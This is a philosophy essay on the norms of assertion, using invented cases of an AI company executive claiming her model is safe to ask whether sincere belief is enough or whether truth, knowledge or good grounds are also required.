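# Norms of assertion and whether sincere belief is enough for an AI executive's safety claims

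## Assertion, sincerity and grounds

An assertion is a claim that something is the case. Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued about what a speaker needs in order to make one properly. Some hold that the speaker need only believe the claim. Others hold that the claim must be true, that the speaker must know it, or that the speaker must have good reason to believe it. The dispute becomes practical when an executive of an AI company tells the public that a model is safe and believes it, but has little evidence for it. The executive is not lying, but whether anything else is wrong with the statement depends partly on which of these standards governs assertion.

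### Asserting, asking and supposing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* follows the logician Gottlob Frege in separating the content of an utterance from its force. The content is the part that can be true or false, such as that there is beer in the fridge. The force is what the speaker does with that content. In the entry's examples, "There is beer in the fridge" would ordinarily tell someone something, "Is there a beer in the fridge?" asks a question, and "Put a beer in the fridge!" gives an order.

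Conditionals show why the separation is needed. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" asserts the whole sentence without asserting that it is raining. An executive who flatly says "Our model is safe" at a press conference asserts that the model is safe. An executive who says "If the model is safe, we will release it in March" does not assert this, and neither does one who says "Suppose the model is safe" to work out what would follow.

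Assertoric force is harder to define. A common formula is that the speaker presents the content as being the case, and "assertion" has that sense here. The formula is incomplete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because guesses and conjectures also present their contents as true in some weaker way. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation, an accepted assertion joins the common ground, the propositions that the parties take for granted as they talk. An accepted assumption joins it too, though nobody need believe it, so joining the common ground does not distinguish assertion from assumption. These difficulties matter little for a flat public statement by the head of a company, but they matter more once the speaker adds "we think" or "we expect".

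### Sincerity and lying

A speaker is sincere if they believe what they say, whether the belief rests on a hunch or on a year of testing.

Lying requires more than insincerity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement can be addressed to a general audience, so a person can lie in a magazine advertisement or a published report, and presumably at a product launch.

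These conditions do not include whether the statement is true. A man who wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying unless he believes the statement is false. Conversely, in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery, while believing that Gris is with his cousins. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta's statement is true, but on the traditional definition it is still a lie.

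The definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that her statement is false, whereas the philosopher Arnold Isenberg's wording requires only that she not believe it. Someone who says "it is safe" without having made up her mind is insincere either way, but she is a liar only under Isenberg's wording.

A speaker can also deceive while sincerely saying what she believes. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true and she believes it, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact they had a date the night before. The executive, by contrast, wants the public to believe exactly what she says, and she believes it herself.

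Augustine of Hippo argued in the 390s that a sincere speaker can still be at fault. In *De Mendacio* ("On Lying") he writes that a person who says what he believes does not lie, even if what he says is false. A liar has a "double heart", because he thinks one thing and says another. Augustine then adds of the sincere speaker, "Not that he is without fault, although he lie not". The speaker is at fault if he believes what he ought not to believe, or thinks he knows what he does not know. This holds even when his belief is true, because he has taken something unknown for something known. Augustine calls a person who sincerely says something false "erring and rash".

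The remark just quoted seems to place the fault in believing rather than in speaking. Later in the same work, though, Augustine considers people who take the unknown for known and try only to make others believe what they say. He clears them of lying but not of "the error of temerity". He puts people who speak when there is no need in the same class, and theirs is a fault of speech. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, take the first passage as an early statement of the idea that the norms of assertion require more than not lying, but the later passage supports their reading better.

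### Grounds, justification and knowledge

A speaker's grounds are the evidence and reasons she has for what she asserts. Philosophers call a belief justified when its grounds support it well enough. Despite what the word suggests, the believer need not have defended the belief. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of the belief that five plus five equals ten, which is justified even though most people have never tried to justify it and would not know how to begin.

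A person can have good reason to believe something without believing it for that reason. Ingrid, for example, ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but a black cat crossing her path then convinces her that it is. She has good reason for her belief, but the belief doesn't rest on it. An executive could be in the same position if she knew of thorough test results, ignored them, and trusted the model because she had a good feeling about the team. In what follows, "a sincere speaker with good grounds" means one whose belief rests on those grounds.

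Some philosophers think that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is internal to the believer, such as the evidence she has. Others think external facts also count, such as whether the process that produced the belief tends to produce true ones. The two groups can disagree about whether an executive's belief is justified when she reasons carefully from tests that she doesn't know are unreliable.

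Knowledge requires more than justification. On the traditional analysis a person *S* knows that *p* if and only if

- *p* is true,
- *S* believes that *p*, and
- *S* is justified in believing that *p*.

The truth condition is there because nobody can know something false. Someone may be sure that 84 is a prime number, but they don't know it, because it isn't prime. Likewise, if a model is unsafe, an executive does not know that it is safe, whatever testing she has done. A few philosophers dispute the truth condition, pointing out that sports fans will say they "knew" the home team would lose even after it wins. Most philosophers treat such talk as exaggeration.

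A claim can still be true when no one can prove it. A coin that landed heads did so even if nobody ever looked, and a model may be safe even if no one can show that it is.

The belief condition requires the person to have settled the question, not just to think the claim probable. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If William was confident, on no basis at all, that a coin would land tails, and it did, he still did not know that it would.

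Even the three conditions together are not enough. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described the problem around 770. Travellers looking for water on a hot day mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. Their belief is true and they have a reason for it, but they are right only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many further conditions to exclude such luck, but none has won general acceptance.

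### One schema, four candidates

The present debate about norms of assertion began when the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing and asserting* (1996), asked what would follow if assertion had rules in the way a game has rules. He suggested a single rule of this form:

> One must: assert *p* only if *p* has *C*.

Here *p* is whatever the speaker asserts and *C* is a property still to be filled in. The rule forbids asserting what lacks *C*. It does not oblige anyone to assert everything that has it, and it leaves open whether having *C* is all that a proper assertion needs. Four ways of filling in *C* have attracted most of the attention:

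- the belief norm: assert *p* only if you believe *p*;
- the truth norm: assert *p* only if *p* is true;
- the knowledge norm: assert *p* only if you know *p*;
- the reasonable-belief norm: assert *p* only if it is reasonable for you to believe *p*.

Williamson defends the knowledge norm. The reasonable-belief norm, which many writers call the justification norm, has two versions. One requires only that it would be reasonable for the speaker to believe *p*, while the other also requires that the speaker believe it. The truth and knowledge norms are factive, meaning that they permit only true assertions. On the usual view of knowledge, a speaker who satisfies the knowledge norm also satisfies the truth, belief and reasonable-belief norms. A speaker can satisfy either the belief norm or the truth norm without satisfying the other.

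The comparison with games is imperfect. In chess, an attack that leaves the king an escape does not count as checkmate, but a speaker who breaks Williamson's rule has still made an assertion and is open to criticism for it, as Marsili (2019) explains in *The norm of assertion*. Williamson himself compares the speaker to someone who gives a command without the authority to give it, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. An executive who breaks the rule therefore cannot plead that she never asserted anything.

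She may also break the norm without being able to tell. Looking back on the debate in *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) holds that whatever norm governs assertion, a speaker cannot always know whether she is complying with it. He offers this as a reply to those who object to the knowledge norm because people cannot always tell whether they know something. If he is right, every proposed norm faces the same difficulty.

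Much about the schema remains in dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* collects the doubts. Keith DeRose, who favours the knowledge norm, calls the idea that there is exactly one rule "little more than an item of faith" for Williamson. Several writers think the standard is stricter in some contexts than in others, and Herman Cappelen denies that "assertion" names a distinct kind of act. Marsili rejects much of what Williamson says about the status of the rule, but still finds it plausible that assertion is subject to some rule of this form. That is enough to judge a statement about safety. The four candidates can serve as standards even if more than one of them applies, and even if Cappelen is right, it is still fair to ask what to expect of people who make such statements in public.

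### Improper, wrong and unlawful

Whether an assertion breaks a norm of assertion is a separate question from whether it is wrong all things considered. A speaker who betrays a secret may know that what she says is true, and so satisfy all four norms, yet still ought to have kept quiet. A person who lies to save a life breaks the belief norm but does the right thing. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, observes that all parties to the debate accept that a norm of assertion is worth breaking when someone's life is at stake. Manners, morality and law apply to assertions as they apply to other acts. Marsili gives the example of the rule against talking with one's mouth full, which restricts questions and bets just as much as assertions.

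An executive's statement can be improper as an assertion without also being morally wrong or unlawful. An unfounded remark to a friend over dinner might break a norm of assertion and harm nobody, while the same words in a document for investors might also raise legal questions. These judgments are hard to keep separate because people usually react first to the whole case, including its consequences. Such reactions are therefore poor evidence about which norm governs assertion.

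### The invented executive

In each of the following invented cases, the head of an AI company says "Our model is safe" at a press conference. Assume for now that the speaker and audience share a definite meaning of "safe". Only the facts behind the statement change from case to case.

| Case | Does she believe it? | Her grounds | Is the model safe? | Does she know it is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Poor | Yes | No |
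| 2 | Yes | Poor | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Good | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Good | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Good | Yes | No |

In cases 1 and 2 her only grounds are some impressive demonstrations and her trust in her engineers. In case 3 the company has tested the model thoroughly, but the tests have missed a flaw that nobody could reasonably have been expected to find. Philosophers call this an unlucky assertion, meaning one that is false but made on good grounds. Case 1 is a lucky assertion, which is true but made on poor grounds. In case 4 her claim is true, she believes it, and she has good evidence for it. In case 5 she has equally good evidence but is not convinced by it, perhaps because she is a pessimist, and she says the model is safe anyway.

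Comparing the cases in pairs isolates one factor at a time. Cases 1 and 2 differ only in whether the model is safe, which the executive has not adequately investigated. Cases 2 and 3 differ only in her grounds. Cases 3 and 4 may be identical from her perspective, with the same evidence and confidence, but differ in a fact about the model.

The executive does not lie in cases 1 to 4. In case 5 she lies by Isenberg's definition, and by the traditional one if she actually believes the model is unsafe. Augustine would fault her in cases 1 and 2 for believing what she ought not to believe. His other complaint, against thinking one knows what one does not, also applies in case 3 if she thinks she knows the model is safe, even though she has tested it. Augustine's two complaints can therefore give different verdicts on case 3, as the reasonable-belief norm and the knowledge norm do.

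The question is what, if anything, is wrong in cases 1 and 2. It would be less pressing if the audience could check the claim, as someone who doubts that there is beer in the fridge can open the door. Most people who hear that a model is safe cannot test it and have not seen the company's results. The linguist Mark Jary, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that assertion comes with two kinds of safeguard: sanctions against speakers who mislead, and the hearer's ability to withhold acceptance and consider instead what the speaker believes and intends. The second safeguard does little for the executive's audience. They may judge, correctly, that she means what she says. But her belief is a reason to think the model is safe only to the extent that the belief rests on good grounds, and the audience cannot tell cases 1 and 2 from case 4.

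## Settling what a claim of safety says

The executive and her audience often don't mean the same definite thing by "safe", though we assumed they did in the five cases. Until someone specifies what the word means, no one can tell whether her statement is true or what evidence would support it.

The word "safe" leaves at least five things open. One is the kind of harm, since a model that never helps anyone build a weapon may still give dangerous medical advice. Another is who bears the risk, which could be the adults who use the model, their children, or people who have never heard of it. The claim also needs a time period, because a risk that looks small over a month adds up over ten years. It needs to specify the safeguards in place, because a model behind filters and monitoring is less dangerous than a stolen copy without them. Finally, it needs a level of risk, unless the speaker means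 that there is none.

The executive's claim also has to be true of the model she is talking about. Lawlor (2015), in *Précis of Assurance*, takes from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that a statement is true or false of the situation it is about. In one example, you watch a card game and remark that Claire has the ace of hearts. The player in front of you is really Abby, but Claire is holding that card at another table. Your remark isn't true, because you weren't talking about the other table. Similarly, if the company tested an earlier version of the model, the safety of that version does not make the executive's statement about the released one true.

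### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose everyone agrees that the worry is a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, that the period is the coming year, and that the safeguards stay in place. "Our model is safe" could still mean any of these:

1. The model will not cause a catastrophe.
2. The chance that it will cause one is below 1 in 10,000.
3. The model passed the company's tests.

None of the three follows from another. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10, the first will probably turn out true even though the second is false. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, the second is true, but the first may still turn out false. The third is about something that has already happened, so it stays true whatever the model does next.

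Suppose the executive's staff made 1,000 realistic attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and it refused every time. The company had set "no failures" as the pass mark, so the test records establish the third reading.

The tests give much less support to the second claim. If the model gives in to a fraction *p* of such attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 1,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is still about 5% when *p* is 0.003, so the tests cannot comfortably exclude a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. Suppose that people will make 100 serious attempts during the year, and that 1 in 100 of those that get past the model would end in catastrophe. At that failure rate, the chance of a catastrophe is roughly 100 × 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.003, thirty times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The true chance may be far lower, but the company would need about 30,000 refusals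 in a row to show by this method that it is below the limit, and even that would not show that no catastrophe will happen.

So the same executive with the same test records can fall under different cases, depending on how her claim is read. On the third reading she is in case 4, because her claim is true and she knows it. On the first reading her grounds are poor, and how the year turns out determines whether she is in case 1 or case 2.

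The question the executive is answering usually helps to decide between the readings. "Yes, it's safe" means something different in reply to "Did it get through your tests?" than in reply to "Could this thing kill people?" If she isn't answering a question, a fair rule is to take her words as a reasonable listener would, given what that listener knows. A member of the public who has never seen the tests is unlikely to think she is talking about them. For the five cases, it is simplest to use the second reading and to treat the chance of a catastrophe as a fact about the model and its use, not as a measure of her confidence. In case 4, she therefore needs considerably more evidence than the 1,000 refusals.

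### Guesses, predictions and guarantees

A speaker can put forward the same content with more or less force. In *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, Turri ranks the speech acts that aim at truth by how much credibility the speaker risks. She risks almost none with a guess, a little with a conjecture, more with an assertion, and the most with a guarantee or a sworn statement. Turri compares credibility to money in an account. The speaker puts down a deposit with each claim and gets it back only if she met the standard for that kind of claim. The larger the deposit, the stricter the standard.

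Turri thinks assertion requires knowledge, but he regards the order of the acts as clearer than the exact standard for each. One can therefore use the order without settling which norm governs assertion. The lower end of the order is open to dispute. Mona Simion holds that a speaker may conjecture something only if she knows that she has some warrant for it but not enough, which requires her to know something about her own evidence.

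The first reading of "safe" is about the future, but Benton and Turri (2014) argue in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations* that this does not make it a prediction. Cosmologists predict that the early universe was hot, and someone who missed last night's game can predict who won. On their account, people may predict something when they properly expect it, meaning that their evidence makes it more likely than not. One sign that a speaker is only predicting is that "How do you know?" seems out of place as a reply, while "Why do you think that?" does not. The philosopher Matthew Weiner uses predictions to support the truth norm, because he thinks people can properly predict what they do not know.

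By that standard, an executive could properly predict that there will be no catastrophe even if her evidence put the chance of one at 40%, and nobody would call a model with that risk safe. A prediction therefore gives the public very little evidence that a model is safe. Benton and Turri also find it plausible that speakers should perform the strongest speech act their evidence permits. If so, an audience that hears "We predict there will be no catastrophe" may infer that the company lacks the evidence to assert it outright.

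Turri suggests that a guarantee demands more than an assertion, because to guarantee something you must know that you know it. In *Knowledge Guaranteed*, Turri extends the point to speakers who say "I know". If assertion requires knowledge, someone who asserts that she knows the model is safe presents herself as knowing that she knows it, and so as having the authority to guarantee it. Lawlor reserves "assurance" for claims to know, and thinks the speaker needs evidence that rules out every alternative a reasonable person would want excluded. She contrasts this with a commercial guarantee, which allows for failure and offers a remedy. A company that promises to compensate anyone its model injures has given a commercial guarantee without assuring anyone that the model is safe.

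A speaker can give a guarantee without using the word. In Turri's example, a man on a short walk to the mailbox tells his wife that the front door is locked, and he says so again when she reminds him that he sometimes makes mistakes. In a second version, they are leaving for a week's holiday after a string of burglaries. She points out that the bolt sometimes clicks without locking, and asks again. This time he says he thinks it's locked but had better go back and check. According to Turri, after what she has said, "It's locked" would be something like a guarantee rather than a plain assertion, and the man isn't in a position to give one.

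A reporter can do the same to the executive by saying, "Tests miss things, and thousands of people could die if you're wrong. Is it safe?" If the executive repeats that it is, then on this account she has guaranteed it. Turri adds, more speculatively, that "I think it's safe" might likewise then count as a plain assertion. Other philosophers, such as DeRose, would say instead that the standard for asserting has risen with the stakes. On either view, the executive needs more evidence to repeat the claim than she needed to make it the first time.

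### Whether "I believe" lowers the standard

Executives often soften the claim to "I believe the model is safe". This hedge weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, distinguish hedges that indicate a weak attitude, such as "I think" and "I suspect", from those that indicate weak evidence, such as "apparently" and "perhaps".

Whether "I believe it is" hedges a claim of safety depends on the question it answers. If a reporter asks an executive whether the model is safe, the reply is a weakened claim about the model. If the reporter asks what she believes, the same reply can be a flat assertion about her own mind, and sincerity is enough to make it true. van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle, in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, draw this distinction between hedging a claim and reporting an attitude. An executive who answered the question about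 the model cannot later defend herself as if she had answered the one about her beliefs, though the law has its own rules for statements of opinion. "The yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000" is also a flat assertion, in this case about the size of a risk, even though it sounds cautious. The speaker needs grounds for that number.

Philosophers disagree about how hedging an assertion changes the standard the speaker must meet. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle try to explain why "The talk was about population ethics, I believe" is weaker than the same sentence without "I believe". They argue that the unhedged sentence commits the speaker to knowing what she says, while the hedged one commits her only to whatever a proper belief requires. If a proper belief also required knowledge, adding "I believe" would not weaken the claim.

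Lauffer, in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, replies that belief and assertion both require knowledge, but that an assertion often requires knowledge of a particular kind. A doctor who has only her assistant's word for it may know that a patient has cancer, yet she is not in a position to tell the patient so. On this view, a speaker who adds "I believe" may not need the special kind of knowledge, but still needs knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion Is Weak*, instead hold that the basic rule of assertion is to say what you believe, and that belief does not require much confidence. If so, adding "I believe" can't lower the standard for assertion to the standard for belief, because the two are already the same.

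The difference in strength is hard to deny, and it supports van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle's view unless their opponents can explain it another way. But a speaker who hedges is still somewhat committed to the claim. Lauer, in *‘I believe’ in a ranking-theoretic analysis of ‘believe’*, notes that it sounds incoherent to deny something and add that you believe it, as in "The model isn't safe, but I believe it is".

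In cases 1 and 2 the hedge would not help the executive much. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a speaker must be warranted in holding whatever attitude she signals. An executive who says "I believe it's safe" signals a belief that she does hold, but on poor grounds. She would need a much weaker hedge, such as "It's possible that it's safe", and few companies would want to launch a product with that statement.

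van Elswyk also describes what hedges do to the audience. Listeners with no special reason for doubt may still form a belief when a speaker says "I believe", but not when she says "It's possible". They have no licence to go further than she did. If a newspaper turns "We think it's probably safe" into "The model is safe", the newspaper has to defend the stronger claim itself and cannot refer critics back to her. Hedging can also be strategic. A speaker who has strong evidence may say "I think" to limit the blame if she proves wrong, and her listeners then lose a firmer statement that they could have relied on.

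### The objection that it is only promotion

Someone might object that the norms of assertion don't apply at a product launch. Everyone knows that executives promote their products, so the audience hears "Our model is safe" as a sales pitch, which is no more an assertion than an actor's line is.

Context can change what a speaker does with a sentence. Turri observes that "You will not speak in class today" may be a prediction or an order. The objector could also appeal to Cappelen's doubts about assertion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these rest on how our expectations of speakers vary with context. Perhaps people expect less of a speaker at a launch than of one at a scientific meeting.

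But someone can promote a product by asserting things about it. People often perform one speech act by performing another. Benton and Turri give the example of "Can you pass the salt?", which makes a request by asking a question. The executive promotes the model by asserting that it is safe, and the promotion works only if some of the audience think she means it. It is perfectly reasonable to ask her how she knows, and "I was only promoting it" would be a very odd answer. It would be silly to ask an actor how he knows, since he doesn't need his audience to believe his lines. If the audience distrusts the executive, she has still made the assertion, just as a defendant has still testified even if the jury discounts everything he says.

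Sentences spoken on the same occasion can also differ in force. In Turri's example, a witness under oath swears to her answers about the case, but not to her remark that she needs the washroom. At a launch, an executive who says "This is the most exciting thing we've ever built" may only be expressing enthusiasm, but the reply to a question about biological weapons a few minutes later is an assertion. The objection is stronger for a bare slogan on a banner, which may have no definite meaning. A company that defends its slogan this way has to concede that the public learned nothing about safety from it.

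### Narrow claims and broad ones

Suppose the executive means only that the model passed its tests, but says "Our model is safe", and people watching at home conclude that it won't cause a catastrophe. She knows that what she means is true. Her mistake is choosing words that most listeners would take to mean much more. If she foresees and welcomes this misunderstanding, she misleads them, much as Mary misled John about her ex-boyfriend. If she doesn't foresee it, she is careless with an audience that can't look up the test results. She could avoid the problem by saying which tests the model passed and which harms they covered.

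An executive can also make the broad claim and abandon it when challenged. At the launch she says that the model is safe, and she does not correct the headlines. After an accident she says she only meant that it had passed the company's tests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Unger observed that when a speaker flatly asserts something and then answers a challenge with "Well, I believe so", people normally take her to have retreated to a weaker claim. Switching to a narrower meaning of "safe" is the same kind of retreat, except that the speaker can pretend she is merely explaining her original statement.

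Sometimes she really is explaining what she meant, and the best evidence is what she did before the challenge. If she was answering a question about the tests, or corrected journalists who reported the broader claim, she probably did mean the narrow one. If she was answering a question about deaths, or the company relied on the broad claim when it argued against further precautions, she is changing her story. She should then be judged on the claim she made at the launch, which the test results support no better than they did then.

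## Whether sincere belief is enough

Defenders of the knowledge norm agree that a speaker should assert only what she believes, but they deny that belief is enough. If belief is enough, the executive in cases 1 and 2 has broken no rule of assertion, however poor her grounds are.

### The case for belief

The philosopher Graham Oppy argues in a 2007 chapter, also titled *Norms of Assertion*, that sincere belief is enough. He first considers the objection that we correct people who sincerely say something false, which suggests that they have broken a rule requiring truth. Oppy agrees that such a speaker has made a mistake, but he thinks the mistake is in her belief. Her assertion expressed that belief accurately, so he finds no fault with the assertion itself. He treats poorly supported statements the same way.

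Oppy's main argument concerns what assertion is for. He imagines people who never misjudge a fact in front of them but seldom come across the facts they need. They would use assertion mainly to pass facts along, so a rule requiring truth would make sense for them. Real people often form false beliefs, even about important things, and can improve them by comparing them with other people's. Oppy therefore takes the main purpose of assertion to be debate and criticism, which work only if speakers say what they sincerely believe.

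Oppy also argues from disagreement. Two equally informed and careful people may disagree about whether God exists, and at least one of them must be wrong. Oppy thinks both can say what they believe without breaking any rule of assertion. If assertion required truth or knowledge, at least one of them would break a rule just by stating their view.

These arguments are most persuasive when the listeners can argue back. Oppy mentions a possible exception, the elementary school classroom, where speakers just pass information on. The executive's press conference is more like that classroom than like a debate between equals, because the public has no test results to set against her opinion. Oppy also allows that special kinds of assertion, including "authoritative assertion", may have stricter rules than assertion in general. Statements by the head of a company about its own product seem a good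 candidate. Someone who accepts Oppy's view could therefore say that the executive follows the general rule but breaks a stricter one for people who speak with authority.

### When belief has its own rule

The philosophers Kent Bach and Frank Hindriks also think that the only rule on assertion itself concerns belief, but they end up demanding much more of the speaker. Hindriks (2007), in *The status of the knowledge account of assertion*, starts from the traditional view that to assert something is to express a belief in words. On his definition, you express a belief when you intend your hearer to take your words as a reason to think you hold it. Liars do this too. He then argues as follows:

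1. In situations of normal trust, one must express a belief only if one has it.
2. So in situations of normal trust, one must assert *p* only if one believes *p*.
3. One must believe *p* only if one knows *p*.
4. So in situations of normal trust, one must assert *p* only if one knows *p*.

The restriction to normal trust allows for justified lies, such as lying to a Nazi who asks whether you are hiding Jews. A press conference is presumably a situation of normal trust. Bach reasons in the same way as Hindriks, who quotes him as saying that the knowledge rule for assertion just combines a belief rule for assertion with a knowledge rule for belief. Hindriks says that his account can be adapted if belief turns out to require something other than knowledge. If belief requires only good grounds, for example, the same reasoning leads to the reasonable-belief norm.

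Ball, in *Deriving the Norm of Assertion*, objects that "must" changes its meaning during the argument. In the first two steps it expresses a moral duty to be sincere, but in the third it expresses an epistemic duty about how to manage one's beliefs. The executive in case 1 fulfils the moral duty because she believes what she says, but she violates the epistemic duty because she believes it on poor grounds. It doesn't follow that she violated any moral duty by speaking. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* makes a similar point about reasoning. If people ought to believe only what they know, someone who reasons from a belief that isn't knowledge has broken a rule, but not necessarily a rule about reasoning.

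The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford would close the gap by making the duty to believe on good evidence a moral one. Ball suggests a different repair. Suppose that a speaker who asserts something also expresses the intention that her hearer believe it. If she is sincere, she has that intention. People who rely on her word come to know what she tells them only if she knows it herself. So if she doesn't know it, she is trying to get them to believe something they won't know, and in situations of normal trust it is wrong to undermine other people's epistemic duties in this way. Ball regards the repaired argument as incomplete because it doesn't explain why belief should require knowledge. But it does identify how an executive who doesn't know that her safety claim is true may wrong other people, most of whom have only her word to go on.

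### How little confidence belief may take

Mandelkern and Dorst also take belief as the basic rule for assertion, but they think people can reasonably believe, and so assert, things that are quite improbable.

Suppose Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. When someone asks who will win, it seems fine for Jill to answer, "It'll be Claire", though Claire's chance of winning is only 1 in 4. Or suppose 98 people have accepted invitations to a gala and the host, asked how many guests will come, says "Ninety-eight". If each guest has an independent 1% chance of staying away, the chance that all of them come is 0.99^98, or about 37%.

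Mandelkern and Dorst also look at how people prompt, report and respond to assertions. "What do you think will happen in the election?" is an ordinary way to prompt the assertion "Joe will win". If Liam says John will bring Indian food to dinner, a listener can report that Liam thinks so, but not that Liam is certain. "Are you sure?" is a normal reply to an assertion, while "Do you think that?" is odd. They explain these patterns by supposing that a speaker must believe what she asserts but need not be sure of it.

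The best evidence against Mandelkern and Dorst is that "Joe will win, but I don't know that he will" sounds wrong. A rule that assertion requires knowledge easily explains this, because the speaker admits to breaking it. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds wrong too, and nobody has to be willing to bet her life on everything she asserts. They tentatively suggest that a speaker must act as if she were certain while asserting something, even if she admits her doubts a moment later. They concede that they don't know why such a rule would exist.

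They explain weak assertion as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Liam, for example, thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. "He'll bring something" is safe but useless. To illustrate the trade-off with invented scores, suppose a true answer earns 1 point if it excludes nothing, 1.5 points if it narrows the choice to two cuisines and 2.5 points if it names one, while a false answer earns nothing.

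| Liam's answer | Chance it is true | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Indian or Chinese | 80% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Indian | 55% | 1.38 | 0.03 |

Liam should say "Indian" if errors don't matter, but only "something" if they matter a lot, even though his evidence is the same in both cases. Mandelkern and Dorst hold that the right balance between being informative and avoiding error varies with the conversation, and that in the most cautious conversations people may say, or even think, only what they are certain of.

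This matters for the executive because a false assurance about a catastrophe does far more harm than a wrong guess about dinner. Mandelkern and Dorst also assume that the people in their examples are rational and match their confidence to their evidence. Jill knows how many tickets Claire has and would readily admit that the chance is 1 in 4, whereas the executive in cases 1 and 2 may be far more confident than her evidence warrants. The lottery case suggests that people may assert their best guess when they understand the odds, but it doesn't support asserting whatever they happen to feel sure of.

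### The reply that assertion is still strong

Peter van Elswyk and Matthew Benton reply that none of this shows that assertion is weak. They agree that people often say things they don't know without being at fault, but they think this may only show that breaking a rule that requires knowledge is sometimes excusable. Similarly, passengers who let elderly people board a plane first still accept the rule that you wait your turn. A speaker can also give a stronger answer than the question calls for. Someone asked "What do you think happened?" only needs to give a belief, but can say what happened if they know.

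Van Elswyk and Benton also dispute the examples. In one of Mandelkern and Dorst's, a game-show contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began, then says "The war started in 1760" when the host makes her guess. Van Elswyk and Benton think "My guess is that the war started in 1760" would be better, and they report that the people they have asked agree. They add that people who can't answer a question normally say "I don't know", which would be an odd way to decline if assertion didn't require knowledge. They also doubt that a rule about acting certain could keep what people tell each other reliable, and think the rule that does so would have to require knowledge.

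The comparison with queues is not a strong argument on its own, because a defender of the knowledge norm could dismiss almost any counterexample as an excusable breach. Van Elswyk and Benton admit that treating the knowledge norm as a social norm makes it harder to refute with cases. The argument from "I don't know" is stronger. If a reporter asks whether the model is safe and the executive has only a hunch, "I don't know" is a good answer, and nobody would accuse her of withholding an assertion she was entitled to make.

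The two sides disagree less about the executive's case than about the dinner. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that people should sometimes say only what they know, such as when testifying under oath. A question at a press conference about whether a product could kill thousands of people calls for similar care. So even if they are right about everyday conversation, their view does little to defend an executive who has poor grounds for a safety claim.

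### The objection from hunches

The standard objection to the belief norm is that it lets a speaker assert a hunch. Suppose an executive has no test results, only a strong feeling that the model is safe. If that feeling amounts to belief, she meets the norm when she tells the public that the model is safe. Most people would be inclined to say she did something wrong, and researchers have tested how ordinary people react to unsupported assertions.

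Oppy answers that the fault lies in the belief. But suppose two executives hold the same unfounded belief, and one keeps it to herself while the other announces it at a press conference. A rule about belief treats them alike, even though only the second has invited the public to rely on what she believes. She may be unable to stop believing it, but she can keep quiet or say that it is only a feeling.

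A defender of the belief norm can still call the second executive careless in the ordinary moral sense, and say that we don't need a special rule of assertion to explain why carelessness is wrong. I think this position is coherent, but it makes the belief norm much less useful to the executive.

 She could claim to have kept the one rule peculiar to assertion, while conceding that she had no business reassuring anyone.

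### Whether scientists need even belief

Some philosophers think that assertion does not require belief, at least in science. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that scientists may properly publish conclusions that are false, unjustified and not believed. If a safety declaration resembled a scientific paper, it might seem that the executive's claims need not be true, justified or believed either.

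Dang and Bright's main example is an invented scientist, Zahra, who spends months on a new hypothesis and follows the best practices of her field. She publishes a paper advocating the hypothesis, though she knows that existing research does not, on balance, support it and doesn't think she has proved it. The reviewers are sceptical but consider the work sound and useful, and later research shows that the hypothesis is false. Dang and Bright think she did nothing wrong. They also discuss the physicist William Henry Bragg, who wrote in 1908 as if experiments had proved that gamma rays are material, and added that the same was almost surely true of X-rays. On their reading of the history, he neither believed this nor had the evidence to justify it.

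The argument depends on how science is organised. Scientists publish claims partly so that others can decide which to test further, and a claim can deserve testing before anyone has good reason to believe it. Dang and Bright still require evidence. In a passage quoted by Dethier (2022) in *Science, assertion, and the common ground*, they ask the scientist to imagine that her only evidence is her latest study, properly conducted, plus whatever earlier work her field obliges her to consult. That evidence would have to justify her conclusion. An executive who relied on some impressive demonstrations and trust in her engineers would not meet that standard.

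Dethier denies that scientists need a separate standard. He argues that what a speaker may assert depends on what the parties are taking for granted. If Kim and Mira agree to assume *Q* for the sake of argument, and Mira works out that *Q* implies *P*, she can announce "Therefore, *P*!" even though neither knows that *P* is true. Scientists who write for other experts often set aside disputed earlier results in a similar way, because their readers know about those results and can allow for them.

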